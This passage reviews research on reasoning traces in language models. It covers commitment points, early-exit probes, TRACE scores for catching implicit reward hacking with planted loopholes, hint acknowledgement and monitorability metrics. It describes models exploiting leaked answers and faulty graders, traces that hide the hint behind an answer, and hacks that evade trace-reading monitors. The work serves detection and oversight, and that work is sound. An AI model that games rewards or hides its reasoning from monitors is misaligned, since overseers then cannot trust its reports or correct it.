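If the confidence after four successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises most. In gpt-oss-20b's traces the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests that commitment is sudden. The definition alone wouldn't show this, because every trace has a largest rise, even one in which confidence climbs slowly.

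Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Where the boundary fell depended more on the model than on the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise task difficulty. But the two samples aren't comparable, because Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Those traces would mostly come from easy questions, on which models commit to an answer earliest.

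To test whether the later text affects the answer, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5 and forced the model to answer again. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered a fifth of those before it. When they altered half the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 72% of runs for changes after the boundary and 27% for changes before it.

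Altering the later text left all the working before the boundary intact, which made the answers less likely to change. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. The model was still using the later text, so Scalena and colleagues' claim that it has little or no influence is too strong.

They also trained a probe on MATH-500 to tell temporary answers from final ones, and ended the reasoning once the probe had detected a final answer for a set number of sentences in a row. gpt-oss-20b scored 80% on MATH-500 with full reasoning. Stopping after one such sentence saved 39% of tokens and lowered accuracy to about 71%. Stopping after five in a row saved 26% of tokens and lowered accuracy to about 78%.

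As a baseline, the researchers cut every trace at a fixed fraction of its length, from 50% to 95%. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell as low as 57%, and the probe was more accurate at every level of token savings. But this baseline is weak, and it can't be used in practice because the total length is unknown while the model is writing. The calibrated token limit that Dong and colleagues used would have been a harder test.

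The probe also did poorly on some unfamiliar tasks. On ZebraLogic, it saved only 6% of tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 55% with negligible loss, but its conclusion gives a maximum of 35%.

### How often the answer changes

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence in traces from four Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, all from 2025. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote 760 more tokens after the last change. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

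| Task for Qwen3-4B | Traces in which the answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 555 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 847 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 148 |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 647 |

The table gives the unprocessed figures, which average about 550 tokens after the last change of answer. The figure of 760 comes from smoothed data, in which a new answer counts only if it lasts for several sentences. Smoothing removes momentary changes, but it can also remove a real change in the last few sentences of a trace.

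The token averages apparently leave out traces in which the answer never changed. If those traces were included, nearly all the text in the tool-choice traces would count as coming after the last change, but the paper reports a share of 41%. The tool-choice figure is therefore based on about 23 of 1,000 traces, or 12 after smoothing, although it seems to make up a quarter of the 760-token average. Leaving out the unchanging traces also makes the averages understate how much text comes after the answer is settled overall.

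An answer that never changes may still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the answer never changed in 39% of traces, but accuracy was 5.2%. On AIME 2026, accuracy was 72.7%, and only 16% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change of answer.

Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the current answer would be the final one. Using the probe to decide when to stop Qwen3-4B saved 533 tokens per multiple-choice question and lowered accuracy by 2 points. On numeric questions, it saved 502 tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. But saving 1,048 tokens per numeric question lowered accuracy by 19 points, hardly better than stopping at random, which saved 952 tokens and lowered accuracy by 22 points. The paper's main text reports a loss of roughly 4% for a saving of 1,000 tokens, but its detailed results don't support that.

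Stopping almost immediately lowered accuracy by about 60 points on numeric questions and 15 on multiple-choice questions. So even where most answers never change, the reasoning corrects enough of the others to improve accuracy noticeably.

### When the text and the activations disagree

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the text with the activations at every step. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B from 2026, on seven benchmarks. To estimate the probability of the correct answer, they mainly used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to its intermediate activations. They counted the model as committed when this probability exceeded 30%, and checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The activations and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps.

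Li and colleagues labelled 58% of the mismatches "confabulated steps", which they interpret as text written after the model had committed to an answer. This figure is a poor estimate of how much text follows commitment, because the label applies to any mismatch where the probability barely changes, including steps where the text already contains the correct answer and the probability stays low. Such steps may be common, since 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces in which the model hadn't committed at least two steps before the text gave the answer.

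A better test replaced the text of steps that met only this definition. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. At least some of the steps that met only this definition were evidently unnecessary for the answer.

The researchers also measured whether the match between text and activations was correlated with how much written reasoning improved accuracy. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation was −0.42, which suggests that traces reveal least about when the answer formed on the tasks where they help most. But this result depends on one task, ProsQA, and without it the correlation was +0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. ProsQA requires the model to plan a route through a network of facts. Models almost never solved it without written reasoning but solved more than 94% of the problems with it, and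 text and activations matched poorly.

Li and colleagues regard ProsQA as the clearest case of a general trade-off, but the pattern disappears without ProsQA, so it is weak evidence that the trade-off is general. The ProsQA readings are also puzzling because, in one example, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model seemed committed to the correct answer by the first step, even though models can hardly ever solve the task without reasoning. The first step may contain much of the necessary reasoning, or the logit lens may pick up a candidate answer from the question before the model has chosen it.

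### Narration, checking or artefact

Later text that doesn't change the answer may be narration, in which the model justifies an answer it has already settled on. The "New World Order" trace and the small effect of replacing confabulated steps both fit this reading well.

The later text may also be a check on the answer. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so it looks the same as narration in all these measurements. By definition, a late check that changes the answer moves the commitment point to after that check, so only checks that changed nothing can come after the commitment point. Suppose a model rechecks its answer in 100 traces and corrects a mistake in five. The recheck looks performative in the other 95, but removing it from every trace would lose five right answers.

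Li and colleagues argue against this reading because the committed answer never changed during confabulated steps in 314 traces. But they chose those steps because the answer's probability barely changed during them, so the argument is close to circular. In another experiment, they added a request to verify each step. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a different logic test fell from 87.5% to 65%. Extra checking can evidently help or harm accuracy, though each result comes from only 40 questions.

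The commitment point could also be an artefact of forcing an answer. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their forcing phrase pushes the model to commit to an answer it might otherwise have reconsidered. Forcing can also disrupt a model late in its reasoning. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek models that Boppana and colleagues tested on MMLU, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probe's predictions improved.

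An artefact is less likely where the probe and the forced answers agree, as they did for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU. Scalena and colleagues and Datta and colleagues trained their probes on labels from forced answers, so those probes don't provide the same independent check. Even an independent probe shows only that the activations contain information about the answer. Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that reasoning takes place mainly in the model's internal states, but still treats probe readings alone as suggestive evidence. Experiments that change the text or the activations can show more directly what the answer depends on.

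On recall questions, the probe predicts a large model's answer with high confidence from the first token, so the rest of the trace seems best explained as narration of a settled answer. In mathematics, the answer usually changes along the way and stopping early can lower accuracy, so at least some of the later text is probably useful checking.

### Why early agreement can still be wrong

These results are compatible with those of Mo and colleagues, who found that the answer at the first agreement was right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% at the end. Researchers find the commitment point by looking back from the end of a finished trace, while an early-exit rule has to work with only the part generated so far. In the jacket example, Dynasor stops too early, on the wrong answer, even though half of the full trace comes after the commitment point.

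A temporary answer can also look much like a final one. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, Scalena and colleagues found answers that the model gave with an average probability of 0.69 and later dropped. Traces with at least one such answer averaged 688 tokens, while those that went straight to the final answer averaged 306. A rule that stops at the first stable answer will therefore do the most harm in traces where the model has the most reasoning left.

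How often the answer changes also depends on the mix of tasks. Mo and colleagues used only mathematics problems, and Qwen3-4B changed its answer at least once in four out of five numeric problems. The rate that Datta and colleagues report is low largely because their tasks included choosing tools, where the answer almost never changed.

### Counting tokens as effort

A token count includes both the text that led to the answer and the text written after the answer was settled, in proportions that vary by model. At the rates Scalena and colleagues found, a 1,000-token trace from Gemma 4 would reach the commitment boundary after 130–230 tokens, and one from gpt-oss-20b after 430–680. Traces of equal length from the two models could therefore contain very different amounts of the reasoning that led to the answer.

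Counting only the tokens before the commitment point comes closer to measuring effort, and the TRACE score that Wang, Joshi and colleagues use to detect reward hacking relies on cutting the reasoning short in a similar way. But finding the commitment point requires many forced answers or access to the activations, so this method loses the simplicity that makes counting tokens attractive. The count can also be too high, because some tokens before the commitment point belong to dead ends, or too low, because some tokens after it may belong to checks that would have caught a mistake if there had been one.

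A model that commits to an answer early hasn't necessarily taken a shortcut. Qwen3-4B almost always kept its first choice of tool, perhaps because the choice was easy.

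## Measuring effort by cutting the trace short

A model may settle on its answer early because the question is easy or because it has found a shortcut. In October 2025, Wang, Joshi and colleagues published TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), a method for detecting such shortcuts. It measures how much of the reasoning trace the model needs to get the reward, rather than the number of tokens in the trace.

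### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each response, often by checking the final answer or running tests. The grader only approximates what the developer wants. If $R$ is the reward the developer would give with full knowledge and $\hat{R}$ is the reward the grader gives, reward hacking means using a loophole to earn a high $\hat{R}$ but a low $R$.

Wang and colleagues mention two real cases. An AI system for speeding up code on graphics chips appeared to make the code 100 times as fast because it had found a way around the correctness check. Claude Sonnet 4 found the solutions to some programming tasks by looking at later versions of the same code.

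In both cases, a careful reader of the trace could see the hack. A hack is implicit if the trace reads like an honest solution. TRACE is for implicit hacks and is based on the assumption that using a loophole is easier than solving the task. If so, a model that hacks should be able to earn the reward after writing only a small part of its reasoning.

### Early answering as a test of faithfulness

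The underlying test is older than today's reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In a test they called early answering, they made the model answer after every sentence of the trace and counted how often that answer matched its final one.

The area over the curve summarises the result for each set, and is zero if cutting the trace never changes the answer. It was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.02 for the easier of two sets of grade-school science questions. The model got 96% of those science questions right with or without written reasoning, so there was little room for the trace to improve its accuracy.

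Lanham and colleagues treat a small area as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, meaning text that comes after the conclusion is already fixed. They note that a post-hoc explanation can still be true, and that reasoning that does change the answer can still misdescribe how the model reached it. The area is also a poor guide to whether reasoning improves accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-largest area at 0.26, but reasoning raised accuracy on it by only 1 point.

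*LIFT* (2025) adapts the test by measuring how far the log-probability of the answer drops when the later steps are missing, so it can detect when an answer becomes less likely even if the model still gives it.

TRACE changes Lanham and colleagues' method in two ways. It scores individual responses instead of comparing whole tasks, and it checks whether the forced answer earns the reward instead of whether it matches the final answer. The second change matters if, for example, a faulty grader accepts any negative number. A model might answer −3 at one cut and −7 at the next, and both would earn the reward even though they don't match.

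### From forced answers to a score

1. The software cuts a finished trace at set percentages of its length.
2. At each cut, it forces five answers in mathematics or one in code.
3. The grader scores the answers, and the software averages the rewards. For code, the reward is the share of tests passed, or 1 if the program triggers a grader loophole.
4. The software plots the average reward against the share of the trace and takes the area under the curve. This area is the TRACE score.
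5. If the score is higher than the model's average score before reinforcement learning, the software flags the response as a hack.

If $r_k$ is the average reward with a share $u_k$ of the trace, joining the points with straight lines gives

$$\text{TRACE} = \sum_{k} \frac{r_{k-1} + r_k}{2}\,(u_k - u_{k-1}).$$

In this invented example, the software takes ten answers at each of five cuts:

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
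|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Response B | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The final answers in both responses earn the full reward. Response A already earns it nine times in ten with a quarter of its trace, while response B needs nearly all of its trace. If the model's average score before training was 0.40, the software would flag A and pass B. Each response's score would be the same whether its trace had 200 tokens or 2,000.

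The comparison with the untrained model is meant to account for easy questions. The problems a model solves before training are mostly the easiest ones, which take little effort. If it scores higher after training than it did before, even on harder problems, Wang and colleagues conclude that it is probably avoiding the work.

### The planted loopholes

To test TRACE, Wang and colleagues trained models in environments with deliberate flaws:

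| Task | Leaked answer | Faulty grader |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer stands before the question and looks like a problem number | Accepts any negative number |
| Code | The prompt contains a solution and tells the model not to use it, or to admit it if it does | Accepts any program that contains "else" |

They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and one Llama model, and trained each until it earned more reward than a model trained without the loophole. Responses were short for reasoning models, with a limit of 1,024 tokens in mathematics and 600 in code.

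One leaked-answer problem asks how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form, and it begins with the answer, "24." The hacking model first worked out a different number in its trace, then appeared to correct itself and answered 24. When the researchers cut the trace off before the correction, the model could already answer 24.

To identify hacks that used leaked answers, the researchers replaced the right answer in the prompt with a wrong one and counted the response as a hack if the model then failed. To identify hacks that exploited faulty graders, they regraded the same response with the flaw removed.

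### How well it detects hacks

Wang and colleagues report their results as F1 scores, which combine precision $P$, the share of flagged responses that are hacks, with recall $Q$, the share of hacks that the method flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.$$

Suppose there are 160 hacks, and a method flags 100 responses, of which 80 are hacks. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.62.

The baseline was a trace-reading monitor, a language model that reads the question and the response and judges whether the response is a hack. The monitor was a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for code. In the single-model test, one 3-billion-parameter model answered questions with and without leaked answers, and each method had to identify the hacks. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 close to 1.0, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. In code, TRACE scored about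 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1, because a model that copies a program can write a sensible explanation of it.

The score of 0.6 is less impressive than the gap suggests, because F1 rises as hacks become more common, even for a method that flags every response. Such a method gets an F1 of 0.6 if 43% of responses are hacks and 0.67 if half are.

The honest group in the single-model test also includes answers to prompts with no leak, so a method could do well by detecting whether the prompt contains the answer. Another experiment avoids this problem by giving both the hacking and honest models prompts with leaked answers. The honest model still needed most of its trace to earn the reward, so a disguised answer in the prompt is not enough to produce a high score. TRACE beat the monitor in this experiment too.

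TRACE also worked when only part of the training data had a flaw. Its F1 score soon rose above 0.8 when about a quarter of the mathematics data had leaked answers, or when half of it had a faulty grader.

Exploitation of the faulty mathematics grader was especially hard for the monitor to detect. In one response, the model derives $n = 22$ and then answers −22, and the minus sign is almost the only clue for a reader. The forced answers are more revealing, because a model that has learned this trick gives negative numbers even at the points where its reasoning is cut earliest.

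### Why length misses the hacks

In Wang and colleagues' training runs, the TRACE score rose sharply when a model began to exploit the leaked answers and stayed flat for the honest model. Trace length didn't distinguish the two models, nor did a measure of how far training had shifted each from its starting point.

Averages for two models could still hide a difference between individual responses. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compared hacked and honest responses from the same model. They used the mathematics problems with leaked answers and AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions on which a model can earn the reward by guessing. These are the average lengths in words:

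| Task and training step | Hacked | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, step 5 | 299 | 288 |
| Mathematics, step 10 | 282 | 292 |
| Logic, step 5 | 441 | 431 |
| Logic, step 10 | 410 | 394 |

The differences are about 4% at most and don't all go in the same direction, so an overseer who counted tokens would learn almost nothing. This is consistent with length working better as a sign of wrong answers, since traces tend to grow when a model struggles, and it has no reason to struggle if it already has the answer.

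A monitor that reads the trace does better when exploiting the loophole requires some reasoning. Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a short calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. A 7-billion-parameter model took longer to learn the loophole, but it had to write out the calculation, so the 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch the exploit. TRACE would probably do worse here, since the model can't answer until it has done the calculation. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, asking the model to wrap up its reasoning at each cut instead of answering at once, and measuring how quickly it finishes.

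### Finding a loophole nobody knew about

Developers could use TRACE scores to look for unknown flaws in a training environment. Wang and colleagues sorted responses from a model trained on partly flawed data into two groups by score alone. They gave samples from both groups to another language model and asked it how the groups differed. That model identified the leaked problem numbers. It didn't find them when the groups were based on the monitor's verdicts instead.

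But the model was told in its prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, which is where the leaked answers were. So although the experiment is decent evidence that TRACE sorts the responses well, it provides little evidence that a language model could recognise a loophole from the sorted responses without being told what to look for.

### When an early reward isn't a hack

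Easy questions are the most obvious source of false alarms. Wang and colleagues say that TRACE is for tasks that need written reasoning, and that it suits multiple-choice questions and some logic puzzles less well because a model can guess. Habitual overthinking could also raise the score. If a model solves a problem in 300 tokens and then rechecks it for 700, it reaches the reward after 30% of the trace. Without the recheck, those 300 tokens would be the whole trace. The researchers propose measuring how much training raises the score on clean questions and adjusting the threshold, but leave this for later work.

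The honest models didn't cause this problem in the experiments. Their scores stayed flat with the main training method. With GRPO, an honest 3-billion-parameter model's score fell during training, which made the hacking model easier to distinguish from it.

The threshold may also miss hacks if the model already exploits hints before training, because its average will be high and later hacks may not exceed it. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a small set of examples that developers believe are free of loopholes, or using a percentile instead of the average. Neither remedy has been tested yet.

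TRACE can't score a response that contains no reasoning. The smallest Qwen2.5 model learned to satisfy the faulty code grader without writing any, so the researchers left it out of that test. In practice, if a reasoning model suddenly stopped reasoning, that alone would be reason for suspicion.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers planted all these loopholes and knew what they were. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real loopholes will probably be subtler. Real loopholes may also take several steps to exploit, and early answers are least informative for that kind.

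### Follow-up tests in 2026

Three papers from 2026 test TRACE or a closely related method. Each also proposes its own method, which gives its researchers a reason to present TRACE as the weaker option, although one of the papers shares an author with the original TRACE paper.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, compared TRACE with a GPT-4o monitor using leaked answers, faulty graders, and an explicit hint that a Stanford professor believes a certain answer is correct. The models given the explicit hint hadn't been trained to exploit it, a case that Wang and colleagues hadn't studied in detail.

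| Task and shortcut | Qwen2.5-3B: monitor F1 | TRACE F1 | TRACE AUROC | Qwen3-4B: monitor F1 | TRACE F1 | TRACE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.702 | 0.632 | 0.740 | 0.768 |
| Mathematics, leaked answer | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.923 | 0.588 | 0.850 | 0.882 |
| Mathematics, faulty grader | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.941 | 0.620 | 0.842 | 0.866 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.601 | 0.586 | 0.625 | 0.684 |
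| Code, leaked answer | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.708 | 0.215 | 0.608 | 0.678 |
| Code, faulty grader | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.759 | 0.376 | 0.614 | 0.680 |

TRACE beat the monitor in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but its large lead in mathematics shrank or disappeared when the hint was explicit. One likely reason is that an explicit hint makes the answer available to any model forced to answer early, including one that would have solved the problem without the hint. Setting a better threshold wouldn't fix this, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

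For Qwen2.5-3B, the paper reports the same three mathematics AUROCs for TRACE as for self-consistency, a method that measures how often repeated forced answers agree. The code figures for the two methods differ, so the match may be a copying error, and the mathematics figures should be checked.

TRACE is also slow, taking about 4 seconds per response compared with less than 0.2 for the monitor. Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose measuring how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on a few possible answers at each cut. Their method needs no grader, takes less than half a second, and did better than TRACE on explicit hints and in code, but TRACE had the higher AUROC on leaked answers in mathematics.

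Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, also do without the grader. They measure how far into the trace at least four out of five forced answers first match the model's own final answer. On 50 grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-3B typically reached that point 73% of the way through its trace with an ordinary prompt, but only 3% of the way through when the prompt contained the answer. The measure distinguished the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.878, or 0.931 on the 40 problems that the model got right with both.

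These figures look better than the results for explicit hints in the table, but they come from an easier test. Shen and colleagues labelled each response by whether its prompt had a hint, whereas Zhang, Liu and colleagues labelled it by whether the model needed the hint, and Qwen2.5-3B solved 40 of the 50 grade-school problems without one. An early answer shows that the model could reach the solution easily, but not that it relied on the hint. Shen and colleagues describe early commitment as a reason to look more closely at a response, not as proof of a hack.

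The least favourable results come from Wang, Pham and colleagues, who tested TRACE while hacking was still spreading through a model's responses. In mathematics, its F1 was at most 0.53 in the early steps, compared with nearly 1.0 in the original paper, where the mathematics test began only once the hacking model was earning more reward than the honest one. TRACE therefore seems to work best after the hack is established, when a developer has less to gain from the warning. TRACE scored about 0.6 in code and on the logic questions. The monitor did worse in all three cases, with 0.43 at most in the early mathematics steps, 0.1 in code and 0.4 in logic.

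The paper's own method computes how the model's weights would have to change to make each response more likely, and groups responses that need similar changes. It reached about 0.8 in code and logic, but it needs access to the weights and someone to inspect 16 examples from each group.

A stronger monitor might narrow the gap with TRACE, though current ones still miss many hacks. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduces a dataset of 517 coding session records, also called TRACE. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the hacks when given each record alone and 63% when given several to compare.

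The follow-up tests of TRACE and related methods used models with only 3 or 4 billion parameters, none of them from 2026. There seems to be no published test on a large reasoning model, whose traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

### Training on the score

The simplest way to train away hacks is to penalise high TRACE scores, but Wang and colleagues advise caution. They didn't test this, but they expect that a model under this pressure would learn to hack in a way that earns the reward only with the full trace. Models can similarly learn to hide their intentions from a monitor whose verdicts affect the reward.

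Wang, Pham and colleagues tried something milder. They stopped training before hacking took over, sampled new responses, used TRACE to filter out suspected hacks, and trained the model further on the rest. They then measured accuracy on the real task:

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
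| Filtered with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Filtered with gradients | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

Filtering with TRACE beat random selection by 2 to 3 points in mathematics and logic, or about 13 problems out of 440 in mathematics and five out of 230 in logic. In mathematics, 71% of the responses kept by TRACE were honest by the wrong-hint test, compared with 88% for the gradient method. In code, TRACE did no better than random selection, and the extra training made the model worse at the real task.

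## What longer and shorter traces do to faithfulness and monitorability

TRACE cuts a trace into pieces and tests them, but most overseers just read the trace. If they could learn more from a longer one, extra reasoning would be worthwhile as a safety measure, and every method that saves tokens would also weaken oversight. The evidence on whether longer traces help is mixed, partly because researchers have made different comparisons.

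### Traces that leave out the hint

The best-known evidence against long traces comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the trace acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, and the traces that left it out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

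One plausible reason is that a model can cite a hint in one sentence but needs more text to justify the same answer another way. Question difficulty could also contribute, if models both write more and fail to mention hints more often on hard questions.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-27B from 2026. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases.

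Young found no consistent relationship between trace length and acknowledgement rate across the 12 models. The three models with the longest typical traces (2,888 to 3,818 tokens) averaged 69%, and the three with the shortest (827 to 993 tokens) averaged 66%. Each group included one model above 80% and one below 60%.

This doesn't contradict the Anthropic result, because Young compared typical trace lengths across models rather than faithful and unfaithful traces from the same model. The rates also depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's, and Young attributes part of the gap to more explicit hints. A second judging procedure put the overall rate at 82.6%. For unclear cases, that procedure cut the trace to 4,000 characters, roughly 1,000 tokens, so it could have missed an acknowledgement late in a long trace.

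Traces of all lengths revealed the hint far more often than final answers did. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. The search also counts traces that merely repeat the hint, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

An overseer might conclude from the Anthropic result that models should think less. That doesn't follow, as an invented example shows:

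| Thinking setting | Traces that admit the hint | Their average length | Average length of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 200 tokens | 300 tokens |
| Long | 60% | 1,000 tokens | 1,500 tokens |

At either setting, traces that hide the hint are longer than traces that disclose it, but switching to the long setting makes the model more likely to disclose it. Deciding which traces to distrust requires comparing traces within a setting, but choosing a setting requires comparing results across the two, because researchers have to change the length to learn what effect it has.

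### Scoring a monitor

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI researchers built a set of tests for tracking monitorability across models and training. They found most current frontier models fairly but not perfectly monitorable, according to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026).

The planted-influence test that Lewis-Lim and colleagues used on models trained to write shorter traces comes from this set. The planted influence, or cue, favours one answer, and some responses would have given that answer anyway, which makes the monitor awkward to score. Suppose the model gives that answer with probability $p_1$ when the cue is present and $p_0$ when it is absent. The share of cued answers that the cue caused is then at least

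$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

If the monitor flags a share $F$ of the cued answers when the cue is present, its score is

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{F}{R}\right)\sqrt{N_0 N_1},$$

where $N_0$ is the share of responses it correctly leaves unflagged when there is no cue, and $N_1$ is the same share when there is a cue but the model gives a different answer. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

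For example, a model might give the cued answer 50% of the time with the cue and 20% without it, so $R$ is 0.6. A monitor that flags 45% of the cued answers gets 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 for the first part. If it also leaves 90% of each unaffected group unflagged, its score is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. The first part depends only on how many cued answers the monitor flags, so a monitor that flags the wrong 60% would still score 1 on it.

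### Three ways to train for brevity

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three 2025 models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B Think, on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems. They compared three rewards for a response $y$ of length $|y|$.

ThinkPrune cuts the response off after $L$ tokens and rewards it if what remains gives the correct answer:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}(\text{clip}(y, L))].$$

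The limit was 3,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 4,000 for the others. A response that already fits gains nothing by getting shorter.

L1 puts a target in the prompt ("Think for $b$ tokens") and penalises any deviation from it, so a response can also be too short:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}(y)] - \alpha\,\bigl|\,b - |y|\,\bigr|.$$

The group-relative penalty compares several attempts at the same problem. If the shortest has $n_{\min}$ tokens and the longest $n_{\max}$, each attempt gets a length score

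$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{|y| - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}},$$

and the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta\lambda & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \beta\min(0, \lambda) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

For attempts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The shortest attempt earns a bonus only if it is correct, but the longest loses reward either way. The penalty continues even as attempts get shorter, because one of them is always the longest.

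### Predicting the model from its trace

The faithfulness score that Lewis-Lim and colleagues use measures simulatability, or how much a trace helps other models predict an answer. Three models made these predictions, and they always saw the trained model's answer to the original question. Most of the questions described a person and asked for a prediction, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will leave. In another set, the model chose which group a self-driving car should spare.

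Before Olmo 3's length training, the predictors were right 64.2% of the time without the trace and 77.9% with it. This gives a score of (77.9 − 64.2)/(100 − 64.2), or 38% of the possible improvement. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, they were right 65.0% of the time without the trace and 72.4% with it, a score of 21%.

The scores for all the models, in percent, are:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B |
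|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| Group-relative penalty | 33.1 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| L1, target 512 | 30.6 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| L1, target 1,000 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| L1, target 3,000 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained settings. Three of the four exceptions come from Qwen3-8B. With the group-relative penalty, that model's traces became 65% shorter and its faithfulness score rose.

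The largest losses came from a model that L1 training had damaged. Olmo 3's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92% to between 67% and 71%, and it hardly responded to the length targets, averaging 1,231, 1,292 and 1,422 tokens when asked for 512, 1,000 and 3,000. Such damage can't explain every loss, because the group-relative penalty lowered the faithfulness scores of Qwen3-4B and Olmo 3 by 8 to 10 points while leaving their accuracy on MATH-500 almost unchanged.

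### Answers that stop following the explanation

Most of the decline came from inconsistent answers. If a model answers "yes" to the same question in 60% of runs, nobody can correctly predict its answer more than 60% of the time, however good the trace is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often they matched the most common one. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46). They estimate that inconsistency caused more than half the loss in eight of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell. The 15 settings are not all independent, because the three L1 settings for each model share the same weights.

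Olmo 3's diabetes predictions are an example of this. Before training, the model answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others. Its traces named glucose as the deciding factor, and the faithfulness score on this task was 76.7%. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it answered "yes" in 91% of runs for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still named prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but prediabetic glucose no longer reliably determined its answers, and the score fell to 11.8%.

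The trace may still be faithful to a given run if glucose did decide the model's answer in that run. But an overseer who reads it to learn how the model treats patients will form the wrong expectation about the next case. The score measures this error in prediction, not whether the trace misreported what happened inside the model.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures faithfulness differently. One part of its unfaithfulness score rises when an answer depends on steps that shouldn't affect it. The correlation between that part and uncertainty about the answer ranged from 0.48 to 0.88.

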